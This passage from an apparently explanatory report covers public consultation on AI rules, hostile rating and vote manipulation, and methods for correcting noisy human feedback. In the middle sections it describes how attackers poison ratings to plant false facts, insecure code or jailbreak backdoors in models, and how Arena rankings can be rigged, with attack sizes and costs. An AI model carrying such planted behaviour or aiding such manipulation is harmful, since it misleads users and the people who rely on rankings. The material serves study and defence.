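A researcher and a reasoning model each proposed changes to the Spec to reduce the disagreements. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the exercise, gives examples. OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic, party or politician. It didn't allow more political content tailored to particular people, although many participants wanted this. It also postponed allowing erotica for adults, which a large share of participants supported.

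OpenAI had reasons for overruling participants, who judged each response in isolation. Someone who likes a persuasive message written for one voter may not have considered what happens when a campaign sends ten million of them. OpenAI's right to refuse changes also prevents a group from forcing one through by packing the consultation. But it leaves participants with little power, and a company can adopt the changes it already wanted and say the public asked for them.

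The company also didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. It probably could have, since 685 of them returned for the follow-up study that Hitzig and colleagues describe.

### How many people it takes to change a result

Suppose 1,000 people vote on whether an AI bookkeeper should report suspected fraud to the police without asking anyone first, and 520 say yes and 480 say no. An industry group could reverse the result by getting 41 more people to vote no, making it 521 to 520 against, or by persuading just 21 yes voters to switch sides.

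How easily a group can find 41 extra voters depends on who may take part. Imagine a country of 50 million adults in which 50,000 belong to a campaign against AI reporting. If anyone can answer online, the campaign can send thousands of people. If the organisers invite adults at random, only one respondent in 1,000 should be a campaigner. Even if campaigners are ten times as likely as others to accept the invitation, only about ten of the 1,000 respondents will be campaigners.

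Open consultations can be flooded with fake comments, even without chatbots to word each one differently. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules. New York's attorney general concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by the broadband industry had generated about 8.5 million comments in favour of repeal, and a single college student had submitted more than 7 million against it.

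Both AI companies restricted who could take part, which made it harder for organised groups to enter. But a sample can match the population's age and income without its members having been invited at random. Anthropic's participants came through a survey company, and such companies' panels can include bogus respondents or, more recently, AI agents.

Random invitations are slow and expensive, most people decline them, and many who accept will never have thought about AI bookkeepers. An open call is better at reaching accountants, fraud victims and people whom an AI has wrongly reported. Organisers can use an open call to collect arguments and a random sample to count votes. There is then less to gain from flooding the open call with submissions, because a good argument about false accusations is equally good whether one person submits it or 10,000 do.

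Even if 1,000 people were randomly sampled and all answered honestly, a 520–480 vote would not establish that most of the population agrees. The margin of error is about three percentage points, so true support could be below 50%. A developer that acts only on large majorities avoids this problem and makes manipulation harder.

### Asking again after people have seen the results

People who vote once on a rule have to guess how it will affect the model. If Anthropic had shown participants the refused horror story and asked again, many would probably have dropped or reworded "least scary". Huang and colleagues suggest showing people examples of a model's behaviour and letting them discuss the rules with each other, neither of which their 2023 consultation included.

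A second vote is even more useful for rules with delayed effects. Suppose the public votes for an AI bookkeeper to report suspected fraud, and a year later nine in ten reports turn out to have accused innocent people. Voters can then judge the rule by its results. Repeated votes also help reveal non-attitudes.

However, people who see the effects of their votes also learn how to manipulate the outcome. After one round, a group knows roughly how many votes a statement needs and which rival statements to vote down. In the music experiment, listeners changed which buttons they pressed as soon as they learned what the algorithm used. Organisers can't easily tell from the votes alone whether someone has learned from experience or learned to manipulate the outcome.

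### Living constitutions and hostile participants

In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) propose making this kind of revision a permanent process for a publicly backed national AI model, with Denmark as their example. Any citizen could propose a rule or challenge an existing one, and a committee of developers and randomly chosen citizens would decide.

The committee would give each rule one of three labels. A rule is "settled" if nobody has a serious objection. It is "contested" if an informed disagreement about values persists between groups, in which case the constitution records both the main version and the minority's. It is "underdetermined" if the answer depends on the particular situation, for example because countries have different laws. An AI bookkeeper might be told to report fraud to the finance director under the main version and to the outside auditor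 under the minority version. If the same group's views ended up as the minority version year after year, anyone could see it and ask why.

Beltoft and colleagues simulated what would happen if some citizens were hostile. They gave 25 of the committee's 50 seats to developers and filled the rest by lot from 1,000 citizens. In a "capture" attack, hostile citizens proposed harmful rules. In a "dilution" attack, they overwhelmed the committee with false claims that rules were contested. The process passed if at least 90% of the adopted rules were harmless in at least 95% of runs. It withstood capture until more than 55% of citizens were hostile, and dilution until more than 80% were.

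These figures depend heavily on the assumption that every developer is honest. With 55% of citizens hostile, the 50-member committee would have about 14 hostile members. Beltoft and colleagues assume that hostile members vote for a harmful rule 95% of the time and that honest members do so by mistake 15% of the time. A harmful rule would then get, on average, about 19 of the 25 votes it needs. If citizens held all 50 seats, the same probabilities would give harmful rules a majority once about 44% of citizens were hostile.

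The simulated attackers also acted independently. A real campaign would coordinate its proposals and could encourage its members to volunteer for the committee. But a population in which half the citizens are hostile is far worse than most organisers need to fear.

Dilution caused harm by delaying the committee's work. On average across all levels of hostility, 2,737 items were still waiting at the end of a run, and only 40% of the harmless proposals had entered the constitution. Even with no hostile citizens, 465 items were left waiting because the committee could handle only 20 per round. Organisers who expect flooding would need a larger committee or a quick way to dismiss false claims.

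When developers held three quarters of the seats, harmful rules almost never passed, no matter how many citizens were hostile. But citizens could then never outvote the developers, even though the consultation was meant to keep developers from deciding alone. Beltoft and colleagues also worry about "participation washing", in which a committee invites people's views and ignores them, and they concede that this is hard to design against.

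Anthropic and OpenAI both released the data from their consultations, so outsiders can check which popular requests the companies turned down and whether the reasons hold up. Outsiders have no such record to check the rules against when a developer writes them without asking anyone.

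## Hostile ratings from users and leaderboard voters

A developer that hires raters decides who they are and what they judge. It can give several of them the question about cooked rice, mix in test questions, and stop paying anyone who fails them. It has far less control over ratings from a thumbs-up button. Anyone with an account can give one, some people have several accounts, and the person who rates the reply also wrote the question. Someone who wants the model to say that rice keeps for two weeks can ask about rice every day and approve only the replies that agree.

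Because users write the prompts, the developer also loses two of its best checks on their ratings. *Users as Annotators* explains that a platform can't plant questions with known answers or make users judge the same replies twice.

### Teaching a model something false

Early research on poisoning assumed an attacker who could tamper with the training data. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, used poisoned feedback to plant a hidden trigger that makes the model comply with harmful requests. Researchers have since disagreed about how much poisoned data an attacker needs. According to *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), theoretical work suggests that an attacker may need a large set of poisoned comparisons. But Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison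 Samples*, found that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data. If that also holds for ratings, having more honest users would not by itself make a service safer from poisoning.

The attacker in *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) has only a text box and the rating buttons, like an ordinary user. This attacker can't write the model's replies, but can word a request so that the model makes a false statement some of the time, and then approve the replies that contain it. The statement has to appear in some replies but not all, because approval changes little if the model would have made the statement anyway, and the attacker can't approve a statement that never appears.

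In the main experiments, the researchers trained Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters, with KTO, the method that learns from single ratings. They usually used 2,000 rated replies. Of the ratings, 200 were hostile, and the rest came from a public dataset that stood in for honest users. The researchers also checked the results on another model of similar size. The table shows how often the trained model gave the attacker's answer.

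| Attacker's aim | Access | Multiple-choice questions | Open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about an invented animal | Training data | 97% | 93% |
| Facts about an invented animal | Ratings only | 65% | No effect |
| False financial news | Ratings only | 81% | No effect |
| Insecure computer code | Ratings only | 53% | 60% |

Before the attack, the model chose the false statement about the animal 5% of the time and the false news 34% of the time. Its score on a short test of general knowledge stayed around 60%, so a developer who checked only that score would have missed the attack.

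Honest ratings also diluted the hostile ones surprisingly little. With 100 hostile ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. One person giving ten ratings a day could supply 100 in ten days. Hillel and colleagues suggest that ordinary ratings don't cancel the attack because they are about other subjects. That would make obscure subjects the easiest targets. On a question many people ask, such as how long rice keeps, honest ratings would counteract the attacker's, but the experiment didn't test this.

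The results on open questions are much less alarming, and people rarely ask a chatbot to choose between two prepared statements. When asked open questions about the animal or the news, the model kept giving its original answers even when 2,000 of 5,000 ratings were hostile. With 5,000 hostile ratings out of 10,000, it gave false answers 16% of the time. Insecure code was the exception, probably because the model could already write it and the ratings only had to make it do so more often.

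The training method mattered too. With DPO, the attacker's answer appeared in 11% of multiple-choice tests and 5% of open ones. Hillel and colleagues call these results comparable to KTO's, but KTO's multiple-choice figure on the same data was 65%. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a similarly weak effect from poisoning DPO. With 10% of comparisons poisoned, models learned to prefer the attacker's reply in nearly all of the poisoned pairs, but this preference carried over only partly to their responses to new prompts.

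The researchers didn't attack a real service. GPT-5 produced the false statement in 43% of 150 attempts, so attackers can get the kind of reply they need from a much larger model, but the researchers couldn't train GPT-5 on the ratings. They also couldn't test the filters that companies may apply before training. The experiments show that a few hundred ratings can change a small model trained directly on them, which is a good reason not to train models directly on unfiltered ratings.

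### Moving a model up a leaderboard

A hostile voter can change Arena's ranking even if nobody trains on the votes. The ranking is worth manipulating because it influences which models people use and which companies get funding. Arena was valued at $3.1 billion in October 2026, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元*, 2026).

In the first week of September 2026, the top ten models on Arena were within 15 points of each other, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). A model with a 15-point lead wins about 52% of direct comparisons. The second-placed model was two points behind the first and had 72,099 votes. If its opponents were about as strong as it was, roughly 400 extra wins would have closed the gap, though Arena treats a gap that small as a tie.

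Getting those 400 votes is hard because Arena hides the models' names until after the vote and has about 300 models. If it drew them evenly, any one model would appear in one comparison in 150, so the attacker would have to go through about 60,000 comparisons.

Hiding the models' names does little to prevent manipulation. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) identified most models from their word choice with over 95% accuracy. They then simulated attacks using Arena's past votes. Moving a leading model up or down one place took fewer than 1,000 votes, while raising the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127. The attacker needed 206,000 comparisons to cast those 3,127 votes, because they voted only when the promoted model appeared.

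An attacker can save time by also voting in comparisons that don't include the promoted model, because votes against its rivals help it too. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, added 20,000 dishonest votes to about 1.7 million real ones. Voting in every comparison raised promoted models by about ten places on average, compared with four for voting only when the promoted model appeared.

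#### Votes, prompts and extra models

*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested three kinds of manipulation on about 100,000 votes from LMArena (now Arena) covering 55 models.

| Method | What the attacker adds | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic votes | Up to 10,000 dishonest votes | 20 places |
| Strategic prompts | Up to 10,000 comparisons on prompts that suit the model | 15 places |
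| Added models | Ten copies of another model | 15 places |
| Added models and strategic prompts | Both of the above | 45 places |

Adding models can change the ranking because the Bradley–Terry model ranks by Borda count, so a model's place depends on its average share of the vote against all the others. Suppose model B wins 55% of its comparisons with model A. Against C, A wins 80% and B wins 60%. Against D, A wins 40% and B wins 70%. If every pair is compared equally often, A averages 55% and B about 62%. Then someone submits two more models that perform exactly like C. A's average rises to 65% and B's falls to 61%. A now ranks above B, even though every vote was honest and most people still prefer B to A.

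The 45-place gain is an extreme case. Only nine of the 55 models gained more than ten places from that combination, and adding models alone usually raised a model by one to seven places. Small gains are more realistic, and some models rose two or three places with fewer than 2,000 strategic votes, under 2% of the total.

The gains from strategic prompts may be partly luck. Fleisig and colleagues looked for the language in which each model ranked highest and added copies of existing comparisons in that language. One model rose from 33rd to 18th on Hungarian prompts. They accepted any language with at least 20 comparisons, and with 55 models competing, one or two lucky wins could make a model rank highly. A real attacker would have to collect new votes, and the model might do worse in those. A second test, which sorted prompts by features such as creativity and mathematics, still produced gains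 of up to 14 places.

The number of votes an attacker needs grows roughly in proportion to the total number of votes on the leaderboard. Arena's main text ranking has more than 5 million votes, so 2% would be more than 100,000. Its specialised rankings, such as the one for code, are closer in size to the leaderboard in the experiment. None of the three teams manipulated the live site, and in January 2025 Arena said it knew of no attempt by anyone else.

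### The dispute over private testing

A developer can also climb the ranking without any dishonest votes. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, reported that Arena had let a few companies privately test many unreleased versions of a model and publish only the best result. They counted 27 versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release.

Choosing the version with the highest score favours luck as well as quality. A score based on 3,000 votes typically has a standard error of about 6 points, so if 27 versions are equally good, the highest score will be about 12 points too high on average.

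LMArena disputed the size of this effect in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It estimated a boost of around 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and said the boost disappears as new votes arrive. If a model's developer had tested more than ten versions at once, LMArena promised to label the model's score provisional until it had 2,000 new votes. It also said its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as capacity allowed.

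New votes remove luck, as LMArena says, but an 11-point boost would cover most of the gap between first and tenth place in September 2026, and a model gets much of its publicity in its first weeks. New votes also can't correct for a version built to please Arena's voters. In April 2025, Meta's Maverick model reached second place with a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed from the public one, according to the press report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. Users who tried the public version were confused by its high rank.

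The two sides also argued over who gets Arena's data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of it. Arena objected that the critics put open models at only 8.8%, and said the true figure was 40.9%. Much of this disagreement is about definitions, because Singh and colleagues counted fully open-source models (8.9%) separately from models whose weights are public (29.7%). Together, the two groups make up 38.6%.

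They also found that training on Arena data raised a model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 Arena-style prompts. Arena replied that an AI judge scores ArenaHard, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain from real voters. That objection is fair, but companies with more data may still gain an advantage.

Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Most of the critics worked for Cohere, which competes with the companies at the top of the ranking, and Arena now sells evaluations to the developers it ranks. Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every score, including those from private tests, which would let outsiders work out the effect. In its reply, Arena didn't adopt this and restated its policy of publishing results only for models the public can use.

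### Making manipulation expensive

No leaderboard can keep out an attacker who pays enough real people to vote, as Huang, Nasr and colleagues acknowledge. They therefore judge defences by how much they add to the cost of an attack:

$$\text{cost} = \left\lceil \frac{N}{m} \right\rceil c_{\text{account}} + N\,c_{\text{action}} + c_{\text{detector}}$$

N is the number of comparisons the attacker needs, m is the limit per account, and the three costs are for one account, one comparison, and the software that recognises models. Without defences, the attacker pays only for the software, which cost the researchers about $440.

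A limit on votes per account gives little protection if accounts are cheap. If each account costs $1 and allows 100 comparisons, the 206,000 comparisons for the fifth-placed model would take 2,060 accounts and cost $2,060. Requiring a verified phone number makes each account more expensive, but may put off honest voters who want to stay anonymous. Rejecting repeated prompts would cost the attacker far more, because they would have to prepare the software for each new prompt, at about $2.20 per prompt or $450,000 in total. Rejecting repeats wouldn't stop a developer from promoting its own model, because the developer can recognise that model's replies from its own records.

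The same reasoning applies to thumbs-up ratings. If a developer counts no more than five ratings per account on any one subject, an attacker needs 20 accounts to get 100 ratings counted on that subject. The developer still has to decide what counts as one subject, and a careful attacker will try to spread the ratings over several.

**Looking for unusual voting** catches careless attackers. In one of Min and colleagues' simulations, suspending accounts that repeated the same vote removed 80% of the gain from the simplest attack. A statistical test caught several attacks that were more elaborate, but an attacker who made about 20% of their votes normal reduced the test's detection rate to 20% and kept more than 85% of the gain. To detect attackers who imitate normal voters, Huang and colleagues propose publishing a slightly inaccurate ranking, which exposes anyone who copies it but also misleads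 everyone else who reads it.

Min and colleagues also tried discarding votes for a model that was expected to lose. Even with their strictest filter, manipulation still raised a model's ranking by six or seven places. The filter also distorts honest results. If it discards votes against any model expected to win more than 70% of the time, a model that should beat another in 75% of comparisons will appear to win all of them.

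**Changing how the votes count** can weaken the other attacks. When Fleisig and colleagues gave more weight to wins by strong models, the largest gain from added models fell from 15 places to eight, but the average gain rose slightly. To counter strategic prompts, they suggest grouping prompts by language or subject and giving each group equal weight. But a few dozen votes in a rarely used language could then count as much as tens of thousands in English, which would give attackers a new target.

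**Scoring the users** by how often they prefer the stronger of two models, as *Users as Annotators* proposes, works only with enough votes from each person. If μ is the share of comparisons that the stronger model should win and η is a user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full attention, the chance that the user picks the stronger model is

$$P = \tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\left(\mu - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

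If the stronger model should win 74% of the time, a fully attentive user will pick it about 37 times in 50 comparisons, and a random clicker about 25 times. A cutoff of 32 would wrongly exclude about 4% of attentive users and admit about 3% of random clickers. With only ten comparisons, a cutoff of seven would exclude a quarter of the attentive users and admit 17% of the clickers, so the method is unreliable for people who vote only occasionally.

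Removing the lowest-scoring fifth of users raised the trained model's win rate over the original by one to six percentage points. However, the 400 users were simulated, and the careless ones clicked at random. An attacker who votes honestly 45 of 50 times and uses the other five votes to promote a falsehood would still pick the stronger model about 36 times on average, and would pass easily.

### What honest users notice

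A developer could avoid hostile ratings by ignoring users and asking an AI judge instead, but users often know things that the judge doesn't, such as whether a spreadsheet formula worked. Users' corrections are harder to replace than their approval, which isn't always a good guide because even honest users reward flattery.

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) studied 1,000 cases in which users of real chatbots had complained about a reply or corrected it. They had first removed about half of the complaints because these only reflected one person's taste. Two AI models then revised each reply, once after reading the user's comment and once without it. Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the comment and 70% without. For the much smaller Qwen3-8B, the figures were 53% and 26%.

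The researchers then asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to judge both revisions without seeing the user's comment. When only the revision based on the comment had fixed the problem, the judge preferred it in 34% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% for Qwen3-8B. In the rest, it chose the other revision or called a tie. Developers who kept only the feedback that an AI judge agreed with would lose many of the corrections they most needed.

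Another AI judge decided which problems were fixed, and human checks agreed with it only weakly on the real conversations (0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Agreement was 0.81 in a test where Don-Yehiya and colleagues inserted errors into good replies. Feedback helped in that test too, raising the share of errors fixed from 86% to 96% for the larger model and from 43% to 78% for the smaller one. But an AI that knew the errors wrote the feedback, so the test shows how much accurate corrections help, not how often users are accurate.

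These experiments used written comments, which give developers much more information than a thumbs-down. Written corrections also help against manipulation because a developer can check them, no matter who sent them or how many accounts the sender has. For example, a developer can use food-safety guidance to check a correction saying that cooked rice doesn't keep for two weeks.

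## Correcting, discarding or replacing doubtful feedback

Nobody can check 100,000 raters' clicks one by one, but repeated items or hidden questions can show that some of them are bad. The developer can then estimate the errors and correct for them, discard the doubtful answers, or get the judgements from something other than a human rater.

### Estimating who is reliable

If several raters judged each pair, the developer can give more weight to the raters who are usually right. But finding out who is usually right seems to require the right answers, which the developer doesn't have. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate both together:

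1. Take the majority's choice on each pair as a first guess at the right answer.
2. Count how often each rater matches these guesses. This is the rater's estimated reliability.
3. Recalculate how probable each answer is, counting reliable raters' votes for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose three raters are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time. The first picks reply A and the other two pick B. If A is better, these votes have a probability of 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If B is better, the probability is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. If both replies were equally likely to be better before the vote, A now has an 80% chance of being better, even though it lost. The full method keeps a table for each rater, showing how often they give each answer when a given answer is right, so it can also allow for someone who calls every hard choice a tie.

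In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) combined this method with DPO and two similar training methods. In one dataset, 227 raters had made 10,461 comparisons. A simple vote produced ties in 12% of them, while the reliability model produced ties in 29%. The researchers dropped the ties and gave more weight in training to pairs on which reliable raters agreed.

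The tests covered two small language models and two datasets. Scores on the Arena-Hard benchmark rose in 10 of 12 cases, though only four of the gains were statistically significant. With DPO, for example, a Llama 3 model's win rate rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. Simply dropping the comparisons that raters had felt least sure about raised it to 45.2%, so about half of the gain required no reliability model.

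The second dataset didn't record who gave each answer. Huang and colleagues treated all the first-listed answers as one person's, all the second-listed answers as another's, and so on, so the gains on that dataset don't show that the method found the reliable people. In the first dataset, most raters with very low reliability scores had labelled only a few comparisons, so such a score is a poor reason to dismiss anyone.

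The method also assumes that a rater is equally reliable all day. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that datasets usually don't record a rater's state or what the rater saw earlier. If a rater judges well in the morning and clicks at random by evening, the method gives both sets of answers the same middling weight.

### When most raters make the same mistake

Suppose five raters judge every pair, and the better reply is the longer one half the time. Three raters always pick the longer reply, so the majority does too. The other two read carefully and are always right. The first three match the majority every time and get a reliability of 100%, while the careful two match it half the time and appear to be guessing. Repeating the steps gives the same answers, because the three raters with perfect scores still outvote the other two.

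Combining raters' answers can also hide the views of a minority with different values. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) simulated 150 raters, a fifth of whom belonged to a group that disagreed with the rest on some questions. Dawid and Skene's method, a majority vote and three related methods recovered the larger group's answers well. As the two groups disagreed more often, these methods recovered fewer of the smaller group's answers.

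Ivey and colleagues then fitted a model with a separate right answer for each group, which recovered most of the answers from both. It was also better at identifying careless raters, with reliability estimates that had a correlation of 0.81 with the raters' true reliability, against 0.58 for MACE, a related method. But the simulated raters behaved as the model assumes, and the developer has to know which group each person belongs to. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) instead groups raters by how much they agree with each other. Raters grouped this way could share a set of values, or just a habit of picking the longer reply.

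### Training that allows for errors

A reliability model needs several people to judge the same pairs. If each pair has only one vote, the developer can still adjust the training for the estimated share of flipped votes.

Training reduces a number called the loss. For one comparison, the loss L is −ln(P), where P is the probability that the model gives to the recorded choice. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, replace this with

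$$\hat L(A \succ B) = \frac{(1-e)\,L(A \succ B) - e\,L(B \succ A)}{1-2e}$$

where the rater's recorded choice is A and e is the flip rate. The subtracted term cancels out the flipped records on average. Suppose a rater prefers A and the model gives A a probability of 80%. A correct record then produces a loss of 0.22 and a flipped one produces 1.61. With a flip rate of 20%, the ordinary loss averages 0.50. The corrected loss is −0.24 for a correct record and 2.07 for a flipped one, which averages 0.22, just as if there had been no flips.

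The corrected values vary more, so the developer needs more data. Under the assumptions of Chowdhury and colleagues, a flip rate of e multiplies the number of comparisons needed by about 1/(1 − 2e)², which is 2.8 at a flip rate of 20% and 25 at 40%.

To test the formula, the researchers trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews and flipped 40% of the comparisons. Ordinary DPO scored an average of 0.88. The corrected version scored 0.99, the same as training on unflipped data. An older correction, which adds the reversed loss instead of subtracting it, scored 0.83, worse than no correction. The researchers knew the flip rate because they had chosen it, but a developer has to estimate it.

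#### Different error rates for different comparisons

A single flip rate for all comparisons is also unrealistic, since raters rarely choose the wrong reply when one is gibberish but often do when the two are nearly equal. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) estimates a separate flip rate for each comparison from the replies' lengths, how predictable their text is, and the gap between their scores.

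Their loss also reduces the effect of choices that contradict what the model has learned. In the earlier example of two replies whose scores differ by 3, a wrong click had a strength of about 0.95. If the estimated flip rate for that pair is 20%, the strength falls to about 0.12. But a correct click that the model doesn't predict is weakened just as much. If the model already gives a higher score to the claim that rice keeps for two weeks, a food-safety expert's objection will have very little effect.

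Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *CleanRM* that these error rates generally can't be worked out from the doubtful labels alone. If 64% of the recorded choices favour a reply, perhaps 64% of people prefer it, or perhaps 73% do and one record in five is wrong. They therefore set aside 5% of the labels as a trusted sample and used it to estimate error rates for the rest. The table shows how well the resulting reward models predicted correct labels in three datasets. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

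| Correction | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| One flip rate for all labels | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| A separate estimate for each label | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

Pan and colleagues created the errors by flipping labels that they treated as correct. The results therefore show that a small trusted sample helps when the errors follow a pattern a model can learn, but real raters' errors may be less regular. Their method also handles only ratings of single replies, such as likes, and they leave comparisons between replies to future work.

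A trusted sample can also reveal a mistake that most raters share, as long as the people who provide it don't make the same mistake.

### Discarding noise without discarding a minority

A developer can discard an answer without working out what the right answer was, but still has to decide which answers are bad. A common method is to remove the raters who disagree most with everyone else.

Suppose 100 raters answer questions about AI bookkeepers, and 30 of them care more about privacy than about catching fraud. If the developer drops the 20 raters who agree least with the majority, all 20 may come from this group. If so, the group's share falls from 30% to 12.5%, or 10 of the remaining 80 raters. On the questions that divide the two groups, the chance that two random raters agree rises from 58% to 78%. The data look cleaner, but the developer hasn't removed any careless raters. *The Consensus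 Trap* (2026), a review of research on labelling, warns that developers often mistake such manufactured agreement for quality.

Random clickers can do better on this test than sincere dissenters. Someone who clicks at random agrees with the majority on half of the pairs, while a sincere dissenter might agree on only 40%.

Repeated items can separate dissenters from random clickers. A dissenter with a 5% chance of flipping any given answer should answer about 18 of 20 repeated pairs the same way both times, while a random clicker should do so on about 10. If the developer keeps only annotators who match on at least 15 pairs, about 99% of these dissenters and 2% of random clickers will remain.

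Careless raters often don't click at random. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three common filters on two datasets in which earlier quality checks had identified the careless or dishonest raters. Most of these raters answered much like everyone else. Those who stood out tended to give nearly the same answer every time, so they would pass a test that checks whether raters answer repeated items consistently.

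The filters did little good in either dataset. In a survey of 207 crowd workers, 40 of whom had failed the checks, no filter classified people more accurately than keeping everyone. In a set of safety ratings by 123 people, two of the filters helped slightly, but only when they removed no more than about 4% of raters. Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing less than 5%, because removing more moved the average answer further and further from that of the honest raters.

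Developers can also ask raters what they based their answers on. In the data behind *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), people labelled posts, for example as hateful or merely offensive, and highlighted the words that decided their choice. On the disputed posts, people who chose different labels highlighted the same words about as often as people who chose the same label (an overlap of 0.59 against 0.57, where 1 is identical). They had apparently noticed the same things but judged them differently, which carelessness does not easily explain.

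Ghafouri and colleagues suggest excluding answers that fail every consistency test, giving less weight to those that pass only some, and keeping consistent answers even when few people share them. Even this approach can change the results, since removing inconsistent raters reversed some of the majority verdicts in PluriHarms.

### Does cleaning improve the trained model?

*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 cleaning methods by training a Llama 3 model on the data each one produced. Some methods removed suspicious comparisons, while others kept them and swapped the winner and loser. The table shows, for four of the methods, the average score that a separate reward model gave to the trained models' replies.

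| Treatment | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Remove if most of six reward models object | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Swap if most of six reward models object | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Remove if one AI judge objects | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Swap if one AI judge objects | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |

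Removing suspicious comparisons usually worked better than swapping their preferred and rejected replies. When Yeh and Li read 50 of these comparisons from HelpSteer2, they found many vague or empty requests, to which neither reply was likely to be good. Swapping can't fix such a comparison, and it makes the label wrong wherever the rater had judged correctly.

Cleaning often made results worse. On HelpSteer2, eight of the 13 methods lowered the score. Even the best method failed in some other set-ups, and with a training method called CPO it lowered the HelpSteer2 score from 6.9 to 4.3. Its gains elsewhere may partly reflect similarities in how reward models score answers, because the method used reward models to select what to remove and another reward model scored the outcome.

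Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had more success with swapping in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They raised their best reward model's average score on seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6 by adding discarded comparisons with the choice reversed. A reward model trained on human-checked labels had helped them identify which comparisons were wrong, so they probably reversed fewer correct ones.

#### How much to remove

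Automatic methods can flag a large share of the data. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) flagged 39% of the 321,600 entries in Anthropic's public HH-RLHF dataset. A flag is only an estimate, so some flagged choices will be correct but unusual.

One way to filter feedback is to discard close comparisons. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), Anthropic's 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant left out comparisons in which the crowd worker had stated only the weakest preference. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) finds that models learn less from 5,000 close pairs than from 5,000 clear ones, but it also cites work in which removing close pairs made DPO worse. It recommends training on clear pairs first.

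*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compared two filters for discarding the closest pairs. The choice of filter made almost no difference when discarding 20% or 40% of pairs, but discarding 90% sharply reduced performance with either filter. A developer can therefore discard some close pairs, but a model trained only on easy choices has no hard examples to learn from.

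### Replacing human judgements

#### AI judges

An AI judge can compare replies for hours without getting bored, and it has no incentive to rush or vote strategically. But it is trained on human writing and often on human ratings, so it can favor long or flattering answers, as people do. A single judge also repeats the same mistake across the whole dataset.

Liu and colleagues started with a reward model that scored 71.0 on average and tested two ways of filtering extra comparisons. Filtering by a group of AI models raised the score by only 0.1 points, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3. Showing the AI models similar comparisons that people had already labelled added another 0.9 points to the AI result. The AI models dated from 2025 or earlier, and current models are much more capable, so the gap may now be smaller.

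The human advantage depended heavily on working conditions. In a separate test, raters who saw only the conversation and the two replies improved the score by 0.4 points, which could be chance, since the test's three batches of data differed by up to 0.6 points on their own. Giving raters notes on what a good reply should contain raised the gain to 1.1 points, and adding search engines and AI assistants raised it to 3.2. The raters could use AI to run code or look things up, but they had to make the final decision themselves. Developers may lose little by replacing hurried raters with an AI judge, but they may gain a lot by giving the same raters time and tools.

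AI judges are also much better at some subjects than others. On a set of difficult answer pairs, OpenAI's o3-mini picked the correct answer every time for coding but only 67.5% of the time for questions that tested knowledge. People still have to choose the judge, write its instructions and check a sample of its verdicts.

#### Written principles

A developer can have an AI judge replies against written rules or a checklist instead of asking it which reply is "better". For the rice question, the checklist might include whether the reply gives a safe time limit and whether it says to refrigerate the rice promptly. This avoids relying on raters who each understand "helpful" differently, and anyone can read the list and object to it.

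*Checklists* trained models on such scores and attributed the improvement more to the scores themselves than to the choice of filter. But if the person who writes the checklist believes that rice keeps for two weeks, the AI will apply that error to every reply. A vague rule, such as the public's request for the "least scary" response, can also backfire. People use their judgement when they write the rules, and again when two rules conflict.

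#### Tasks with checkable answers

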